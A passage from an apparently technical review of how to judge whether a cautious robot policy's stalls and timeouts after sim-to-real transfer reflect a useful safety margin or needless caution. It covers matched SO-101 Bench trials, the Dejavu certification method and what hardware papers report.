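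*SO-101 Bench* is a good model for such a record. Hickok ran each of the five policies on 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm, without changing the policy in between. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto an overhead camera's image and placed the real objects inside them. Hickok compared the camera's view with a reference image before every trial, and alternated between the four vision-language-action models so that gradual changes in the setup wouldn't favor one of them.

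| Policy, 45 layouts each | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot | Succeeded only in simulation | Succeeded only on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 38 | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 17 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 79 | 57 | 10 |

The totals alone show a net loss of 47 successes. Comparing the trials in pairs also shows that 67 outcomes changed and identifies the 57 trials for the developer to look at first.

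Little in those trials suggests caution. GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine on the robot. Hickok attributes the low success on bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin being much lighter than the simulated one, since a trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. Some of the larger objects were also 10–30% smaller in simulation than in reality. A developer could test the bin explanation by putting a weight in the real bin and repeating the trials.

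A fair comparison needs matching policies as well as matching layouts. In another experiment, Hickok compared one policy trained and tested on the real arm with another trained and tested in simulation, over 906 matched tasks. The real-world policy succeeded in 61% of them and the simulation policy in 45%. Hickok points out that this gap can't be attributed to the simulator, because the two policies learned from different data.

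### Finding out whether the caution prevented harm

Matched trials show where the timeouts arose, but not whether the robot would have crashed if it had kept going. To find that out, the developer has to run a less cautious version, with an operator at the emergency stop and cardboard or foam in place of anything fragile. The developer can create this version by switching off or turning down a filter, or by retraining a constrained policy with a looser limit and otherwise identical settings.

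Suppose a less cautious version of policy A runs on the 28 layouts where A timed out. It succeeds in 20, collides in two and times out in six. Caution probably didn't cause the six remaining timeouts, so the developer should check the sensors and motors in those layouts. In the other 22, A's caution prevented 20 successes and two collisions. That caution was a safety margin if one collision does more harm than losing ten tasks. The developer should also run the less cautious version on the 72 layouts where A didn't time out, because it may collide where A succeeded.

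A stall should be judged by what the robot could sense when it stopped, rather than by what happened afterwards. When A stopped, it may have been unable to tell the 20 layouts where the looser version succeeded from the two where the robot would have crashed. If all 22 looked alike to its sensors, the chance of a collision was about 9% in each, and stopping every time could be reasonable near a child. Better sensing would then help more than a looser constraint.

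The developer can also check directly whether a stalled robot was in danger. If it slowed down on a smooth floor, measuring the grip shows how fast it could safely have gone. If it stopped in front of a gap, an operator can try to steer the same robot through by remote control. The operator should see only what the robot's sensors detect, as the human expert did in the *SLIM* trials. Otherwise the test can show only that a safe path existed, not that the robot could have detected it.

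Together, the tests suggest these explanations for a group of stalled trials:

| In matched simulated trials | Looser version on the robot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finishes | Finishes safely | Needless caution that appeared in transfer |
| Robot finishes | Often collides | Useful caution about a hazard missing from the simulator |
| Robot times out | Finishes safely | Needless caution learned in training |
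| Robot times out | Often collides | Safety margin learned in training |
| Either | Still times out | Probably something other than caution |

"Often" has no fixed meaning here. It depends on how much harm a collision does compared with an unfinished task.

### Certifying a less cautious policy before it runs

Supervised tests expose the robot to some of the harm that its caution was meant to prevent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a method, Dejavu, for checking a new policy before it controls the robot, using only data from a policy that is already running safely.

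It gives more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. Suppose the current policy drives slowly in 90% of its decisions and fast in 10%, while the new one would drive fast in 20%. Slow decisions never cause a collision, and fast ones cause 0.1 collisions on average. The current policy's expected cost is 0.01 collisions per decision. Dejavu multiplies the cost of each fast decision by 0.2/0.1 = 2 and of each slow one by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The weighted average is 0.02, which is the new policy's expected cost, calculated without running the new policy.

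In a longer run, each decision affects the situations that follow, so Dejavu multiplies the ratios from successive steps to get a weight. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the current one to choose each of 50 actions in a row, the weight reaches 117, and one unusual run can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and Tangri and Calliess train each new policy to stay close to the current one. The guarantee assumes that the weights don't reach the cap, because capping them can make the new policy look safer than it is.

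Dejavu uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost. The bound stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep collecting data with the current policy and switch to the new one as soon as the bound falls to the safety limit. If the bound doesn't reach the limit within a set amount of data, the developer keeps the current policy.

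Each switch carries a small risk of error, and over many updates these risks would add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed total risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half, the next a sixth, then a twelfth and so on, so the shares never exceed the total. In their experiments, the chance of ever running a policy that exceeds the limit was at most 10%. An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it can produce worse candidates, which need more real data to pass or don't pass at all.

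A developer could use Dejavu to reduce caution in steps, starting with a very cautious policy and making each new candidate slightly faster. In their work on SPiDR, As and colleagues also reduced caution in steps, but they had to run each looser setting on the robot to measure its effect.

However, the method can't help a frozen robot, because records from a policy that never drives fast contain no evidence about driving fast. Certifying a policy also takes much more data when its cost is close to the limit. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs required. Dejavu may therefore reject safe policies, and some unnecessary caution will remain.

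The test covers only the cost, so a new policy could pass it and still be slower than the old one. The developer should estimate the reward too, using the same weighting. Dejavu also assumes that the runs are independent and that the robot and its surroundings don't change, but motors wear out and floors get wet.

All three of Dejavu's benchmarks run in simulation, without hardware. In one, a simulated runner incurs a cost when it exceeds 3.21 m/s. The others are a navigation task with 16 hazard zones and a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares. A second simulator stands in for the real world, and Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulator more optimistic than this one. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept its safety guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. An older certification method was safe but barely improved on its first policy.

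On two of the tasks, the experiments allowed up to ten million steps in the stand-in for the real world. A robot that acts 20 times per second, as Chuang and colleagues' hand does, would need about 139 hours to take that many. This may be practical for a fleet of warehouse robots that are working anyway, but not for a single laboratory robot.

### What papers report about hardware

Few hardware tests provide enough information to tell a safety margin from a failure. The table shows whether each of seven papers counts timeouts separately from collisions, gives a speed or time, and includes results for the same robot without the constraint or filter.

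| Hardware test | Timeouts separate? | Speed or time? | Unconstrained baseline on the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues (SPiDR) | No | No, reward and cost instead | No, the baseline keeps the constraint and drops only the added pessimism |
| Chuang and colleagues (robot hand) | Partly, drops are separate but other misses are not | Time to first drop | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (HazardArena) | No | No | Yes, a model without refusal training |
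| Hu and colleagues (AEGIS) | No, video only | No | No figures |
| Gao and colleagues (ASAP) | No, tracking errors instead | No task times | Not applicable |
| Li and colleagues (NeuronsGym) | No | Average speed | No, every policy trained with a collision penalty |
| Hickok (SO-101 Bench) | No | Median time until the robot stopped | Not applicable |

Some of these gaps are understandable, since ASAP, NeuronsGym and SO-101 Bench didn't set out to study caution. But the SPiDR tests measure only the effect of the added pessimism, because the baseline is also constrained and any loss of speed from the constraint would affect both policies. He and colleagues' simulated results for the Go1 are a better example to follow, because they include successes, collisions, timeouts and speeds for policies with and without a constraint.

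A paper that tests a cautious robot on hardware should report:

- how each trial ended: safe success, success with damage, collision, timeout, protective stop or human intervention
- the time limit, what the clock counts, and separate times for successes and failures
- the outcome of each trial paired with the same policy's outcome on the same layout in simulation
- results on the same layouts with the constraint or filter loosened or removed
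- which trials the researchers repeated or left out, and the rule they used for stepping in
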